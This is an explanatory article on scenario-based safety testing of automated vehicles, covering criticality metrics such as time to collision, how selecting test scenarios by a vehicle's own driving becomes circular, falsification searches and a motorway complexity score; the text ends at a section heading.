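# Circularity in selecting critical test scenarios for automated driving

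## Scenario-based testing and how criticality is measured

Scenario-based testing assesses the safety of automated vehicles. Engineers select short traffic situations, run the driving function through each one, mostly in simulation, and judge how it behaved. Road traffic can produce an unlimited number of situations, so the value of a passed test depends heavily on which ones the engineers selected. They often select them using criticality metrics, which measure how close a vehicle came to a collision.

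### The mileage problem

One alternative to scenario-based testing is to drive a prototype in real traffic until its record can be compared with that of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take. Their benchmark was the 2013 US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability that a vehicle drives a mile without a failure, then showing that reliability with confidence C takes n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a failure. For the human fatality rate and 95 per cent confidence, n is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

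That estimate is lenient because it assumes that nobody dies. If the vehicle's true fatality rate were instead 20 per cent below the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference with 95 per cent confidence. This would take about 500 years. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparable estimate for Germany of 6.6 billion test kilometres for an automated motorway function.

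These estimates date from when Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. In September 2026 its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, reported more than 270 million fully autonomous miles, with 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. Injuries are far more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20 per cent lower injury rate would take 161 million miles, so this mileage can now support statistical comparisons that were impossible in 2016. But Waymo's vehicles drove most of these miles in service, after the company had judged them fit for the road. A developer who needs evidence before releasing a vehicle or a major software change cannot wait for miles driven in service. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, still call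 large-scale road testing impractical for this purpose.

### Describing a cut-in

Most of a motorway journey contains nothing worth testing. Scenario-based testing leaves those stretches out and concentrates on events such as the cut-in, in which another car changes lanes into the gap ahead. For example, a vehicle is travelling in the left lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a slower car in the right lane pulls out in front of it.

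The instant in that event when the slower car crosses the lane marking is a scene. *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, by Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings, the movable objects and the states of everyone involved, together with the relationships among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes. It has no agreed length, though Riedmaier and colleagues put the typical duration at around ten seconds.

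The ego vehicle is the vehicle from whose point of view engineers describe and measure the scenario, here the faster car in the left lane. The system under test is the driving function, or the vehicle carrying it, that engineers are evaluating. In a test of automated driving, the system under test controls the ego vehicle, but ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, the glossary for a widely used scenario file format, also applies the term "ego vehicle" to a car driven by a human in a driver experiment. A recording of ordinary traffic can therefore have an ego vehicle but no system under test.

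*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the three levels of detail that most of the field now uses. A functional scenario is a description in words, like the one above. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, such as an ego speed of 25 to 36 m/s, a speed of 15 to 30 m/s for the other car, and a gap of 10 to 80 m at the lane marking. It may also attach probability distributions to the ranges, or conditions such as "the ego vehicle is the faster of the two". A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example an ego speed of 30 m/s, a speed of 20 m/s for the other car and a gap of 40 m.

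Only a concrete scenario can run on a simulator or test track. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a scenario a "test case" only if it also has pass and fail criteria.

### From sources to verdict

Riedmaier and colleagues lay out the whole process as a chain that runs from sources through a database to selection, execution and assessment.

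Sources of scenarios include expert knowledge, standards, accident records and recorded driving, and each has gaps. Accident records show where human drivers failed, so they are of little use for identifying new kinds of accidents that automated vehicles might cause. Drones can film every vehicle on a road without disturbing the traffic, but one drone-based method covers only about 400 metres, which the ego vehicle in the cut-in would cross in 13 seconds.

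Software then extracts scenarios from this material and stores them in the database. If it finds several thousand cut-ins, engineers can use them to estimate the ranges and distributions of gaps and speeds for the logical scenario. The distributions give information about exposure, which is how often a scenario occurs in real traffic.

Testers run the selected concrete scenarios in a simulator, on a proving ground or on a public road. Almost all of the research that Riedmaier and colleagues surveyed used simulation because it is cheaper and safer. Testers first assess each run individually. Using these results to estimate accident rates in traffic is a separate step, which Riedmaier and colleagues count among the main difficulties of the approach.

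### Choosing the concrete scenarios

Selection is the link in the chain that has attracted much of the research. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on this problem alone. They define a critical scenario as one with a potential risk of harm that engineers need to consider explicitly. (A complex scenario, one that is difficult in itself, need not be critical in this sense.)

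The most direct way to find critical scenarios is to filter recorded traffic. A program computes a criticality metric for every recorded cut-in and keeps those whose value is beyond a threshold. Test vehicles can also do this while driving, so that they store only the critical segments. The advantage of this method is that the scenarios really happened, but critical events are rare, so collecting many of them requires a lot of recorded traffic.

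Sampling for coverage starts from the logical scenario instead and spreads the tests over its parameter space. A simple version takes evenly spaced values from each range and combines them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A cut-in with five parameters and ten values for each gives 100,000 concrete scenarios, or more than eleven days of simulated driving at ten seconds each. Testers therefore use coarser steps, boundary values or combinatorial methods that cover the important combinations with fewer runs. Even spacing also ignores how often each combination occurs on the road. If testers draw the values from measured distributions instead, the share of runs that fail estimates how often the system would fail in that type of scenario. However, most of the sampled scenarios will be harmless, because most cut-ins in real traffic are harmless.

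Falsification gives up on representing traffic and searches for scenarios in which the system under test breaks a safety requirement. It works as a loop:

1. An optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest value of some cost, starts with a few concrete cut-ins.
2. The simulator runs the system under test through them.
3. A cost function turns each run into a number, which is lower the closer the run came to a violation.
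4. The optimiser uses these numbers to propose new gaps and speeds, and the loop starts again.

Riedmaier and colleagues describe an example in which Tuncali and colleagues had the optimiser vary the target speed of a vehicle in a collision-avoidance test, with a cost function that used time to collision. Unlike a database of recorded traffic, such a loop uses feedback from the system under test. Falsification finds weaknesses in far fewer runs than blind sampling, which makes it useful during development. It is a poor basis for estimating accident rates, because the optimiser is designed to concentrate its samples on the worst cases. It also cannot prove that no violations exist when the search finds none.

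### Time to collision

Filtering and falsification both need a numerical measure of criticality. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines criticality as the combined risk to the road users involved if the traffic situation continues. Each metric captures only some aspect of that risk.

The best known is time to collision (TTC), which goes back to traffic-conflict research in the 1970s. In its general form it is the shortest time after which two road users would occupy the same place, according to some model of how they will move. If the model predicts no contact, the value is infinite. For two vehicles in one lane that both hold their speed, it reduces to:

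TTC = gap / (speed of the ego vehicle − speed of the vehicle ahead)

When the other car in the example crosses the lane marking, the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 30 − 20 = 10 metres per second, so TTC is 4 seconds. If the ego vehicle takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 30 metres at the same closing speed, and TTC drops to 3 seconds. The ego vehicle then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. One second later, the gap is 22 metres, but the closing speed has fallen to 6 metres per second, so TTC has risen to about 3.7 seconds.

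Each of these values describes a single scene. To rank or filter whole cut-ins, engineers need one value per scenario, and they usually take the value from the worst scene. For TTC that is the minimum, which is 3.0 seconds for this cut-in. Time exposed TTC instead adds up the time during which TTC is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 4 seconds, the total here is about 2.2 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues also list means, sums and quantiles, and see no basis yet for calling any one of them the best in general.

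Time to collision (TTC) works well when one vehicle follows another, but much less well in other situations. Just before a lane change, while two cars are still in parallel lanes, a model that extends their current motion predicts no contact, so TTC is infinite however close they are. TTC is also often infinite at intersections, because a simple model predicts a collision only if both road users reach the same point at the same moment. Metrics such as worst time to collision, which considers many possible movements, partly address this weakness.

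### Other families of metrics

De Gelder and colleagues adopt a grouping by Cai and colleagues that sorts the many alternatives by what they measure:

- **Time and distance gaps.** Besides TTC, this family includes time headway, the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead, and post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and another entering it.
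- **Required braking or steering.** These metrics express how hard a vehicle must brake or swerve to avoid the collision.
- **Energy.** Metrics of this type use quantities such as kinetic energy to estimate how severe a crash would be.
- **Probability of collision.** Here the metric allows for uncertainty about what road users will do next, for instance by simulating many possible continuations and estimating how likely a crash is.

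Some metrics combine several of these, which obliges their designers to decide how much weight each part gets.

The choice matters even in a simple case. The table covers the cut-in until the two speeds match. The required braking is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, assuming the car ahead holds its speed.

| Time after crossing the lane marking | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Time headway | Required braking |
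|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 4.0 s | 1.33 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 1 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3.0 s | 1.00 s | 1.67 m/s² |
| 2 s | 22 m | 6 m/s | 3.7 s | 0.85 s | 0.82 m/s² |
| 3 s | 18 m | 2 m/s | 9.0 s | 0.82 s | 0.11 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 17.5 m | 0 m/s | infinite | 0.88 s | 0 m/s² |

TTC and required braking are both at their most critical after one second, just as the ego vehicle starts to brake. Time headway does not account for closing speed and reaches its lowest value almost two seconds later, when TTC is already high again. Depending on the thresholds, a filter on headway might keep this cut-in while a filter on TTC discards it, or the reverse. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that no general criticality metric for all scenarios exists yet, and Westhofen and colleagues recommend using several together.

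### Selecting and judging

Testers can use a criticality metric as a selection metric, to choose which scenarios enter the test set, and as part of a pass criterion, to help decide whether the system under test passed a scenario after driving it.

Suppose a team keeps every recorded cut-in with a minimum TTC below 4 seconds. The example has a minimum TTC of 3.0 seconds, so it enters the test set. The team then runs its driving function through the cut-in and requires that no collision occurs and that TTC never falls below 1.5 seconds. If the minimum TTC in this run is also 3.0 seconds, the function passes. A TTC low enough to select the scenario can therefore still satisfy the requirement. The team could also use a different metric for each step, such as selecting on TTC and judging on required braking.

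Filters and pass criteria also have different requirements. A filter should above all have high sensitivity, the share of truly critical scenarios that it catches. Letting through some harmless scenarios mostly just wastes computing time. A pass criterion needs a defensible limit, and Westhofen and colleagues point out that a suitable TTC limit may differ between a human driver and an automated vehicle. Even a well-founded limit only determines whether an individual run passes. De Gelder and colleagues stress that criticality metrics do not by themselves establish that a system is safe overall.

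In falsification, the same metric can be used both to select scenarios and to identify failures. The optimiser uses the minimum time-to-collision (TTC) of each run to choose the next scenarios, and a run counts as a failure if its minimum TTC falls below the limit.

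## How to recognise a circular selection

The cut-in described above had a minimum TTC of 3.0 seconds partly because a slower car pulled out and partly because the ego vehicle took a full second to react. Engineers who select scenarios by minimum TTC are therefore selecting partly by how well a person or an automated system drove. The selection is circular when they use the chosen scenarios to judge the same vehicle or model, because the performance they want to measure has already affected which scenarios are in the test.

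### Critical and complex scenarios

Riedmaier and colleagues found that researchers give different meanings to "critical", "complex" and "challenging", and proposed a way to distinguish the terms. "Critical" describes how the ego vehicle behaved in a concrete scenario, so engineers can judge it only after running the scenario, and the result can differ between driving functions. "Complex", which Riedmaier and colleagues treat as a synonym of "challenging", describes the scenario itself. Engineers can judge it before the run from the parameter values, regardless of how well an automated vehicle performs.

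In the interviews for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), one practitioner said that the team does not know whether a scenario is critical "until we test it", and so has to test all the relevant ones.

Despite the proposal, people still use "critical" and "challenging" inconsistently. Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020) use the same definitions in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* and point to two papers whose "critical" scenarios are really challenging ones. In those papers, an optimiser moves the surrounding traffic to minimise the area in which the ego vehicle could drive safely. That calculation does not depend on how well any particular vehicle drives. Because a scenario's label is a poor guide, it is better to check the formula behind it. If the formula uses the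 ego vehicle's position, speed or braking after the conflict began, it measures the vehicle's driving as well as the traffic.

The term "ego vehicle" makes a circular selection easy to miss. Ponn (2021), in *How to Define System-Specific Corner Cases for the Type Approval*, uses "ego-vehicle" to mean the vehicle under test, but the ego vehicle in a recording often has a human driver. "The ego vehicle came within 1.1 seconds of a collision" can therefore describe a commuter's car on a motorway or the automated vehicle awaiting approval.

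### One cut-in, two vehicles

Suppose a car has just cut in 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The car ahead holds its speed, and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared as soon as it reacts.

If the ego vehicle reacts after 0.5 seconds, the gap has by then shrunk to 25 metres and TTC is at its minimum of 2.5 seconds. TTC drops no further because the closing speed now falls quickly enough. When the two speeds match, the gap is still 12.5 metres.

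A vehicle that reacts after 1.5 seconds starts braking with a gap of 15 metres and a TTC of 1.5 seconds. TTC keeps falling for about another 1.4 seconds, to about 1.12 seconds, when the gap is 5 metres and the closing speed is about 4.5 metres per second. This vehicle also avoids the collision, but by only 2.5 metres.

For any reaction time between 0.5 and 1.75 seconds, the minimum in this example follows from one formula:

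minimum TTC = √(2D / a)

Here a is the braking deceleration and D is the distance left when the speeds match, which is 17.5 metres minus 10 metres for every second of reaction time. A vehicle that takes longer than 1.75 seconds to react hits the car ahead. The traffic is the same in every case, so all the variation in minimum TTC comes from the ego vehicle.

Ponn and colleagues adopted a critical TTC value of 1.5 seconds from earlier traffic research. A filter that keeps scenarios with a minimum TTC below this value keeps the cut-in if the late-braking vehicle drove it and discards it if the early-braking vehicle did. The filter's result changes at a reaction time of 1.3 seconds.

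A team can check any test set by asking whether the same scenarios would have entered it if a different vehicle had been driving. If not, the selection depends on the driving. Whether it is also circular depends on which vehicle or model the team then evaluates.

### Four kinds of dependence

"Circular selection" is not an established term, and authors rarely name the problem. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020), in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, come closest with what they call the re-usability issue. They point out that scenarios filtered from recordings are critical for the vehicle or driver that made the recording, but may be easy for the next vehicle. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, raise a related objection to an earlier method, which generated scenarios for a driving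 function while that function was learning to avoid pedestrians. The search depended on the function's current state, which kept changing, so in their view it did not produce a set suitable for testing. These situations differ, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

**A scenario is selected because the recorded driver performed poorly.** Ponn and colleagues give an example from highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways. Other researchers had presented vehicle 1034 on one of its tracks as a critical case. Ponn and colleagues rated the scenario itself as only moderately difficult, because the vehicle was travelling at about 20 km/h and had enough room to swerve. The driver had handled a fairly easy situation badly, and they see no benefit in including the scenario in a database for evaluating different automated vehicles.

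A filter meant to find difficult traffic is mismatched if it picks up a weakness of the recorded driver instead. Such a filter also leaves out hard situations that a good driver handled smoothly. The selection becomes circular only if the recorded vehicle is also the one tested, for example when a developer's test cars store their own critical moments and the developer then judges the same software on them.

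The mismatch can also affect scenarios outside the recording. *How to Rationalise the Sampling of Test-Scenarios in Automated Driving* describes a method that relates the criticality observed in highD to the words that describe each scenario, then uses those words to predict the criticality of unobserved scenarios. These predictions therefore also depend on the habits of the filmed drivers.

**The behaviour of the system under test affects which scenarios are selected.** This happens in every falsification loop. Some papers also build it into their definition of a critical scenario. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024) defines one as a scenario in which the automated vehicle fails to complete its task. The dependence is harder to spot when a learned model replaces the simulator. Some of the methods that Zhang and colleagues reviewed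 train an approximation model on scenarios with known criticality and use it to rate new ones. If the known criticality values came from runs of the system under test, its behaviour affects the selection even though it has not driven the new scenarios when they are selected.

Selecting scenarios with several systems reduces the circularity but does not remove it. *SafeBench* (2022) ran 3,140 generated scenarios with four driving algorithms and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of them collided. The aim of finding scenarios that are dangerous for more than one algorithm is sensible. But the rule guarantees that the four algorithms' average collision rate in the selection runs is at least 50% on the retained scenarios, however rarely they collided in the original set. A fifth algorithm that took no part in the selection would have no such minimum, so comparing it with the other four on these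 scenarios would be misleading.

**A team selects test cases with the same simulation it wants to check.** Suppose the simulated vehicle reacts after 0.5 seconds and the real one after 1.5 seconds. A search in the simulator rates the cut-in above as harmless and drops it. The team then takes the most critical simulated scenarios to a proving ground to check whether the simulation is accurate. Those scenarios may not include the cut-in where the simulated and real vehicles differ most. The team is judging the simulation model, so its conclusion can be wrong even if the vehicle is safe.

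**One metric serves as both selection metric and pass criterion.** Either use is fine on its own, but if the team applies the same threshold to the same run for both, every selected scenario is a failure by definition. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* comes close to this, because a time to collision at or below a threshold, or braking beyond a limit, both makes the scenario critical and marks the vehicle's run as a failure.

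The other problem arises even if the recording and the test use different vehicles. TTC is infinite for two cars driving side by side in parallel lanes, so a TTC filter can miss a near-sideswipe. If a similar near miss happens during the test, a TTC pass criterion misses it too, and it doesn't count against the vehicle.

### Several metrics from one run

A team might try to make its selection more robust by requiring several metrics to agree. For the cut-in with the two reaction times, they do:

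| | Reacts after 0.5 s | Reacts after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | 2.5 s | 1.12 s |
| Highest required braking | 2.0 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| Smallest gap | 12.5 m | 2.5 m |

The late-braking run is more critical by all three metrics. But the runs differ only by one second of reaction time, which changes every row of the table. The agreement makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one formula. It doesn't show whether the cut-in would have been critical for another vehicle, because all the numbers in a column come from the same drive.

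The clustering method of Schütt and colleagues shows the same thing on a larger scale. It is meant to reduce the many similar concrete scenarios in one logical scenario to a small representative set. In their first experiment, the ego vehicle turns right at an intersection while a truck and another car hide a pedestrian who is about to cross. An optimiser chose about 400 combinations of the ego vehicle's starting position, the pedestrian's waiting time and the other car's speed, using criticality metrics to decide which to try next.

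A program then compared the runs, either by the path of the ego vehicle or by how a criticality metric changed over time. It used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two time series to find the best match, so two otherwise similar runs still count as similar if the vehicle braked a little later in one of them. A clustering algorithm grouped the runs. The authors proposed keeping 15 extreme cases from the edge of each of two clusters, plus typical cases from the centre, for a total of 32 scenarios.

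All the criticality metrics marked the same diagonal band of parameter values as critical, where the car and the pedestrian reach the crossing at nearly the same time. The choice of metric therefore hardly mattered here. However, every metric scored runs of the same ego vehicle, the only participant that did not simply follow a predefined path. A driving function that approaches the crossing more slowly could shift the band, probably for all the metrics. The clusters and the 32 representatives would then change too.

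In a second experiment, at a T-intersection, Schütt and colleagues ran the ego vehicle with a cautious, a normal and an aggressive behaviour model. Selecting a representative set with each model and comparing the three sets would show how much of the reduction depends on the behaviour model.

### Which way the bias runs

A circular selection can make the vehicle look better than it is, but it can also make it look worse, as an experiment by Hauer and colleagues shows. They simulated a lane change behind another car with three versions of one automated driving system. System A planned with a time gap of 0.5 seconds to other cars. System B was a repaired version with a gap of 1.2 seconds. System C was system B with a gentler speed controller, which a developer might introduce for passenger comfort.

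For each system, a genetic algorithm ran 400 simulations to search for the lane change with the smallest margin above a required safety distance. Each system then drove through all three resulting scenarios. The table gives the margins in metres, and a negative margin means the system violated the safety distance.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scenario found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
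| Worst scenario found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Worst scenario found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

Every system has its lowest margin in the scenario that the search found for it. A looks much more dangerous than C on A's worst scenario, but on C's worst scenario, C fails and A has 20 metres to spare. A test set built from one vehicle's failures makes that vehicle look worse than the others, and the ranking can reverse when the failures come from another vehicle.

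After a repair, the bias reverses and makes the system look safer than it is. System B passes A's old failure case with a margin of 5.6 metres, but its margin in its own worst case is only 2.8 metres. A team that retested B only on the old case would overestimate its worst-case margin by a factor of two. A system with other, undiscovered faults could also pass the retest, because the set contains only the cases that failed last time.

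An old test can stop testing anything of interest after the function changes. Hauer and colleagues, and later Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* (2021), describe a lane-change function that cuts too close to another car. The developers make it more defensive and repeat the test. The function now stays in its lane, so the run contains no lane change in which a violation could occur. Pretschner and colleagues accept that the scenario still tests whether the function correctly stays in its lane, but they see no reason to prefer it to any other scenario in which the function does so. In their view, replaying old cases without such a reason is no better than testing at random.

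Chance adds to the effect. Suppose that random sensor noise gives a vehicle a 5 per cent probability of failing in each of 1,000 scenarios. The first round produces about 50 failures. If the team reruns those 50 scenarios with the same software, it will see about two or three failures. If it had changed the software between rounds, it could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the change.

Old failure cases can still be useful. System C violated the safety distance in all three scenarios, so a retest on the cases from A or B would have caught the fault that the gentler controller introduced. The experiment covers only one manoeuvre and three versions of one design, so it shows that reuse can hide a fault but not how often this happens.

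Ponn and colleagues recommend concentrating on the previous version's critical scenarios after a small change to the driving function, and Hauer and colleagues accept reuse where an engineer can justify it, for instance because the driving behaviour has not changed. Rerunning a failed scenario is the obvious way to check whether a repair worked, but it can't show what else is wrong.

### What a search for failures can establish

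Dependence on the system under test, which has looked like a defect so far, is intended in falsification. A single violation is enough, however the search found it, and a search that ignored the vehicle's particular weaknesses would be worse at finding one. *A Real-time Critical-scenario-generation Framework for Testing Autonomous Driving System* (2022) states that its critical scenarios adapt to the target under test. Hauer and colleagues recommend keeping the logical scenarios and searching them again for every new system.

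The results can be very specific. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports tests of a policy based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a car follows the one ahead. The policy kept a safe distance from a road user going straight through an intersection, but it braked early and then oscillated. It avoided head-on collisions but had side collisions when it moved sideways. In work zones it often hit traffic cones, apparently because it reacted less to small obstacles than to vehicles. A developer can act on each of these findings, while a catalogue of another vehicle's failures might well have included no scenarios with cones.

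A failure counts as evidence against the vehicle only if the vehicle could have avoided it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that pushing a system to its limits makes it harder to avoid rejecting it wrongly. An optimiser that is allowed to place a car 5 metres ahead at a closing speed of 20 metres per second will find a collision every time. Avoiding that collision would require braking at 40 metres per second squared, roughly four times what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. The failure also must not result from errors in the simulation.

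If it meets these conditions, the failure stands. The fault in reasoning comes later, when someone uses the same set of scenarios to support a broader claim:

- **That the vehicle is safe.** A search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. One approach described in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* was to test the worst case and assume that everything milder is safe. This requires an order of severity that holds for the vehicle in question. In the experiment by Hauer and colleagues, the worst case found for system C was harmless for system A, which had a serious fault of its own.
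- **That it fails at a certain rate.** If 60 of 400 runs in a search end in a violation, the 15 per cent mainly reflects how quickly the optimiser homed in on the weak spot. A team can correct for this by weighting the runs, but only if it knows how much more often the search drew each scenario than traffic would have produced it.
- **That it is better or worse than another vehicle.** Testing both on one vehicle's failures is unfair for the reasons above. Giving each vehicle its own search with the same number of runs is fairer, though the result then also depends on how well the optimiser happened to do in each case.

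### How recent methods select scenarios

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 still rely heavily on criticality, but they differ in how the ego vehicle's driving enters the selection.

The newest filters for recorded traffic are designed to predict risk instead of calculating it for every frame. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on risk values computed along the paths that road users actually took. The trained network uses only the first part of a traffic segment to score the risk of what comes next. On one dataset its AUC was 0.792, meaning a hazardous segment scored higher than a harmless one in about 79 per cent of pairs.

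The network's input excludes the end of the segment, so a single driver's lapse there cannot directly raise the score. But the network learned from human driving what usually happens next, so its scores still reflect how people tend to respond. They therefore still don't match an automated vehicle that responds differently, though the mismatch is probably milder than in the case of vehicle 1034.

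In simulation, teams commonly run a vehicle through many scenarios and rate each one by the outcome. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers 1,024 simulated runs. In the 512 runs with another vehicle, the ego vehicle collided 38 times (7.4 per cent), and the average minimum time to collision was 3.68 seconds. A scenario's overall risk level depended partly on how adequately the system responded. Such ratings are useful for diagnosing this vehicle, but a team that carried the high-risk scenarios over into a general test set would be selecting them by this vehicle's responses.

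The same study found lower TTC values when the ego vehicle drove faster than 30 km/h. A logical scenario treats the ego vehicle's initial speed as part of the situation, but on the road an automated vehicle chooses its own speed, and choosing it well is part of driving safely.

Optimisers have also become better at finding more than one kind of failure. In *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) score a run by the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another vehicle, or by their relative speed at impact if they collide. Their genetic algorithm groups runs into "species" in which the vehicles met at similar angles at the most critical moment. It carries the most critical member of each species into the next generation, so a rear-end collision and a side collision can both be kept even if one is more severe.

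This answers the complaint that falsification returns many copies of one failure, but the set still depends on the ego vehicle, because both the score and the angles come from a run that the ego vehicle has already driven. *How unsafe was the scenario?* (2025) proposes a metric for such searches that has the same dependence. The metric considers other ways a reference vehicle could have continued from points along the ego vehicle's path, and engineers can compute it only after the run is over.

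A different approach fixes the manoeuvre before the system under test starts driving. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses road layout, vehicle positions and accident statistics to decide which car will cause the conflict, what it will do and when. A traffic model then carries out the manoeuvre, adjusting the car's path every half second in response to the tested planner (the software that decides where the vehicle drives). The researchers ran five planners on the same 200 recorded scenes. If a planner brakes early, the other car still attempts the same cut-in on the same schedule.

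This removes much of the circularity, since a planner's own failures no longer determine which manoeuvre it faces. The selection still depends partly on driving behaviour, because when Jing and colleagues rank the possible manoeuvres, they check how close each would have come to the path the recorded ego vehicle later took. They also calibrated the strength of the attack using the Intelligent Driver Model.

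The attack is stronger against some planners than others. The traffic model pushes harder towards contact when the two vehicles are on course to pass at a distance than when they are already close. Under the published formula, this adjustment alone can change the pressure by a factor of about seven. A planner that keeps well clear of other cars may therefore face a stronger attack than one that does not, and a comparison of their collision counts has to allow for that.

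## Scoring the scenario before the vehicle drives it

Testers can avoid selecting scenarios based on a vehicle's driving by rating each scenario's difficulty before the system under test drives it. Ponn and colleagues developed such a rating for motorways. They wanted a catalogue of difficult scenarios that would suit any automated vehicle, which independent inspectors could use, for example, for spot checks during certification.

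### A complexity score for motorway traffic

Ponn and colleagues use "complexity" for the difficulty that other road users create. Road layout, roadworks and weather can also make a scenario hard, but the score leaves them out. For each scene, a program calculates 13 attributes of the traffic around the ego vehicle and converts each to a value between 0 and 1. It then forms a weighted sum and takes the highest sum that occurs in the scenario:

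C = max over all scenes i of (w₁·aᵢ,₁ + w₂·aᵢ,₂ + … + w₁₃·aᵢ,₁₃)

Here aᵢ,ⱼ is the value of attribute j in scene i, and wⱼ is the weight of that attribute. The weights add to 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. The highD drone recordings contain 25 scenes per second, and a vehicle typically takes 13.6 seconds to cross the filmed stretch, so a typical score is the highest of 340 sums.

The 13 attributes fall into four groups:

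| What they describe | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Which vehicles are nearby | Number of vehicles; types of vehicle |
| How those vehicles move | Speeds and accelerations; variation among these; how predictable the vehicles are; number of manoeuvres they make |
| How they restrict one another | Number of dependencies between vehicles; manoeuvres open to each |
| The ego vehicle's own situation | Time gap to other vehicles; manoeuvres open to it; area hidden from its view; time left to brake; number of manoeuvres it makes |

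*Improvement and validation of a highway traffic complexity metric for test scenarios* (Yu, 2020), the master's thesis behind the score, explains how the program converts its measurements to a common scale. For example, the program divides the number of nearby vehicles by 11, so five vehicles give a value of 0.45. For predictability, it predicts each vehicle's path by holding its current acceleration constant, then measures how far the real path deviates from the prediction. A deviation of 1.4 metres gives a value of 1.

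No weight exceeds 0.1, so a single attribute can add at most 0.1 to the score. Even seven attributes at their maximum would add up to less than two thirds. High scores therefore come from dense traffic in which many things happen at once. A car that cuts in dangerously on an otherwise empty motorway gets a low score, although the cut-in may be hard to handle. Ponn and colleagues state that they assume each attribute contributes linearly and neglect any interaction between attributes.

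### How experts set the weights

Ponn and colleagues asked 25 experts in the safety assessment of automated vehicles how important each attribute was. Twenty of them also watched videos of 20 highD scenarios and rated how complex each one looked. Giving more weight to the attributes that the experts called important made the score agree less well with their video ratings, so the final weights are a compromise between the two sets of answers.

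The experts hardly distinguished between the attributes. Yu compared all 78 pairs and found a statistically significant difference in only two. In those pairs, the experts rated predictability and variation in movement as more important than the type of vehicle. Yu then started from equal weights and tried 121 combinations.

The result is still close to equal weighting, which would give each attribute 0.077. Seven weights are 0.087, two are 0.1, and only two are much smaller, at 0.02 and 0.01. (At least one circulating text of the paper lists 14 weights, which add up to 1.087. Without one of the repeated values of 0.087, there are 13 and they add up to 1.)

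With equal weights, the score and the experts' typical rating agreed on the level of complexity for 17 of the 20 videos. One of the three exceptions was a scenario that the experts ranked third most complex but that scored only between 0.3 and 0.4. Ponn and colleagues chose the final weights using the same 20 videos, so a better match on those videos would not be independent evidence that the score works. They also regard the list of attributes as complete because no expert proposed another, but this is weak evidence because the experts had just worked through a ready-made list of 13.

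### From 110,507 vehicles to eight scenarios

The highD recordings contain 110,507 vehicles, and any of them can serve as the ego vehicle. Ponn and colleagues narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They removed vehicles with no other traffic around them, which left 110,007 scenarios.
2. They looked for a "challenger", a road user that forces the ego vehicle to react to avoid a possible collision. This left 67,455 scenarios.
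3. They calculated the complexity score and divided the scale into three equal bands. Only eight scenarios fell into the highest band.

Between the second and third steps, the program sorted the scenarios into nine types by the challenger's path. The scores had a similar distribution in every type, so a scenario's type, such as a cut-in, was little help in predicting its complexity.

The last step removes 99.99 per cent of the remaining scenarios, but that figure depends on where the bands begin. The average score is 0.38, and a scenario that Ponn and colleagues give as an example of high complexity scored 0.66, which is at the boundary. They leave open what share of the scenarios a test programme should keep.

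The eight scenarios in the top band would be far too few to find most failures. In the simulations described below, a simple driving function caused accidents in about 2 per cent of scenarios of average complexity. If that rate held for all 67,455 scenarios, there would be more than a thousand accidents, at most eight of them in the top band.

Vehicle 1034, the slow car that another method identified as critical, scored 0.37, slightly below average. This is one hand-picked case, but ranking all 67,455 scenarios by both measures would show how often they disagree.

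### Whether complex scenarios lead to more accidents

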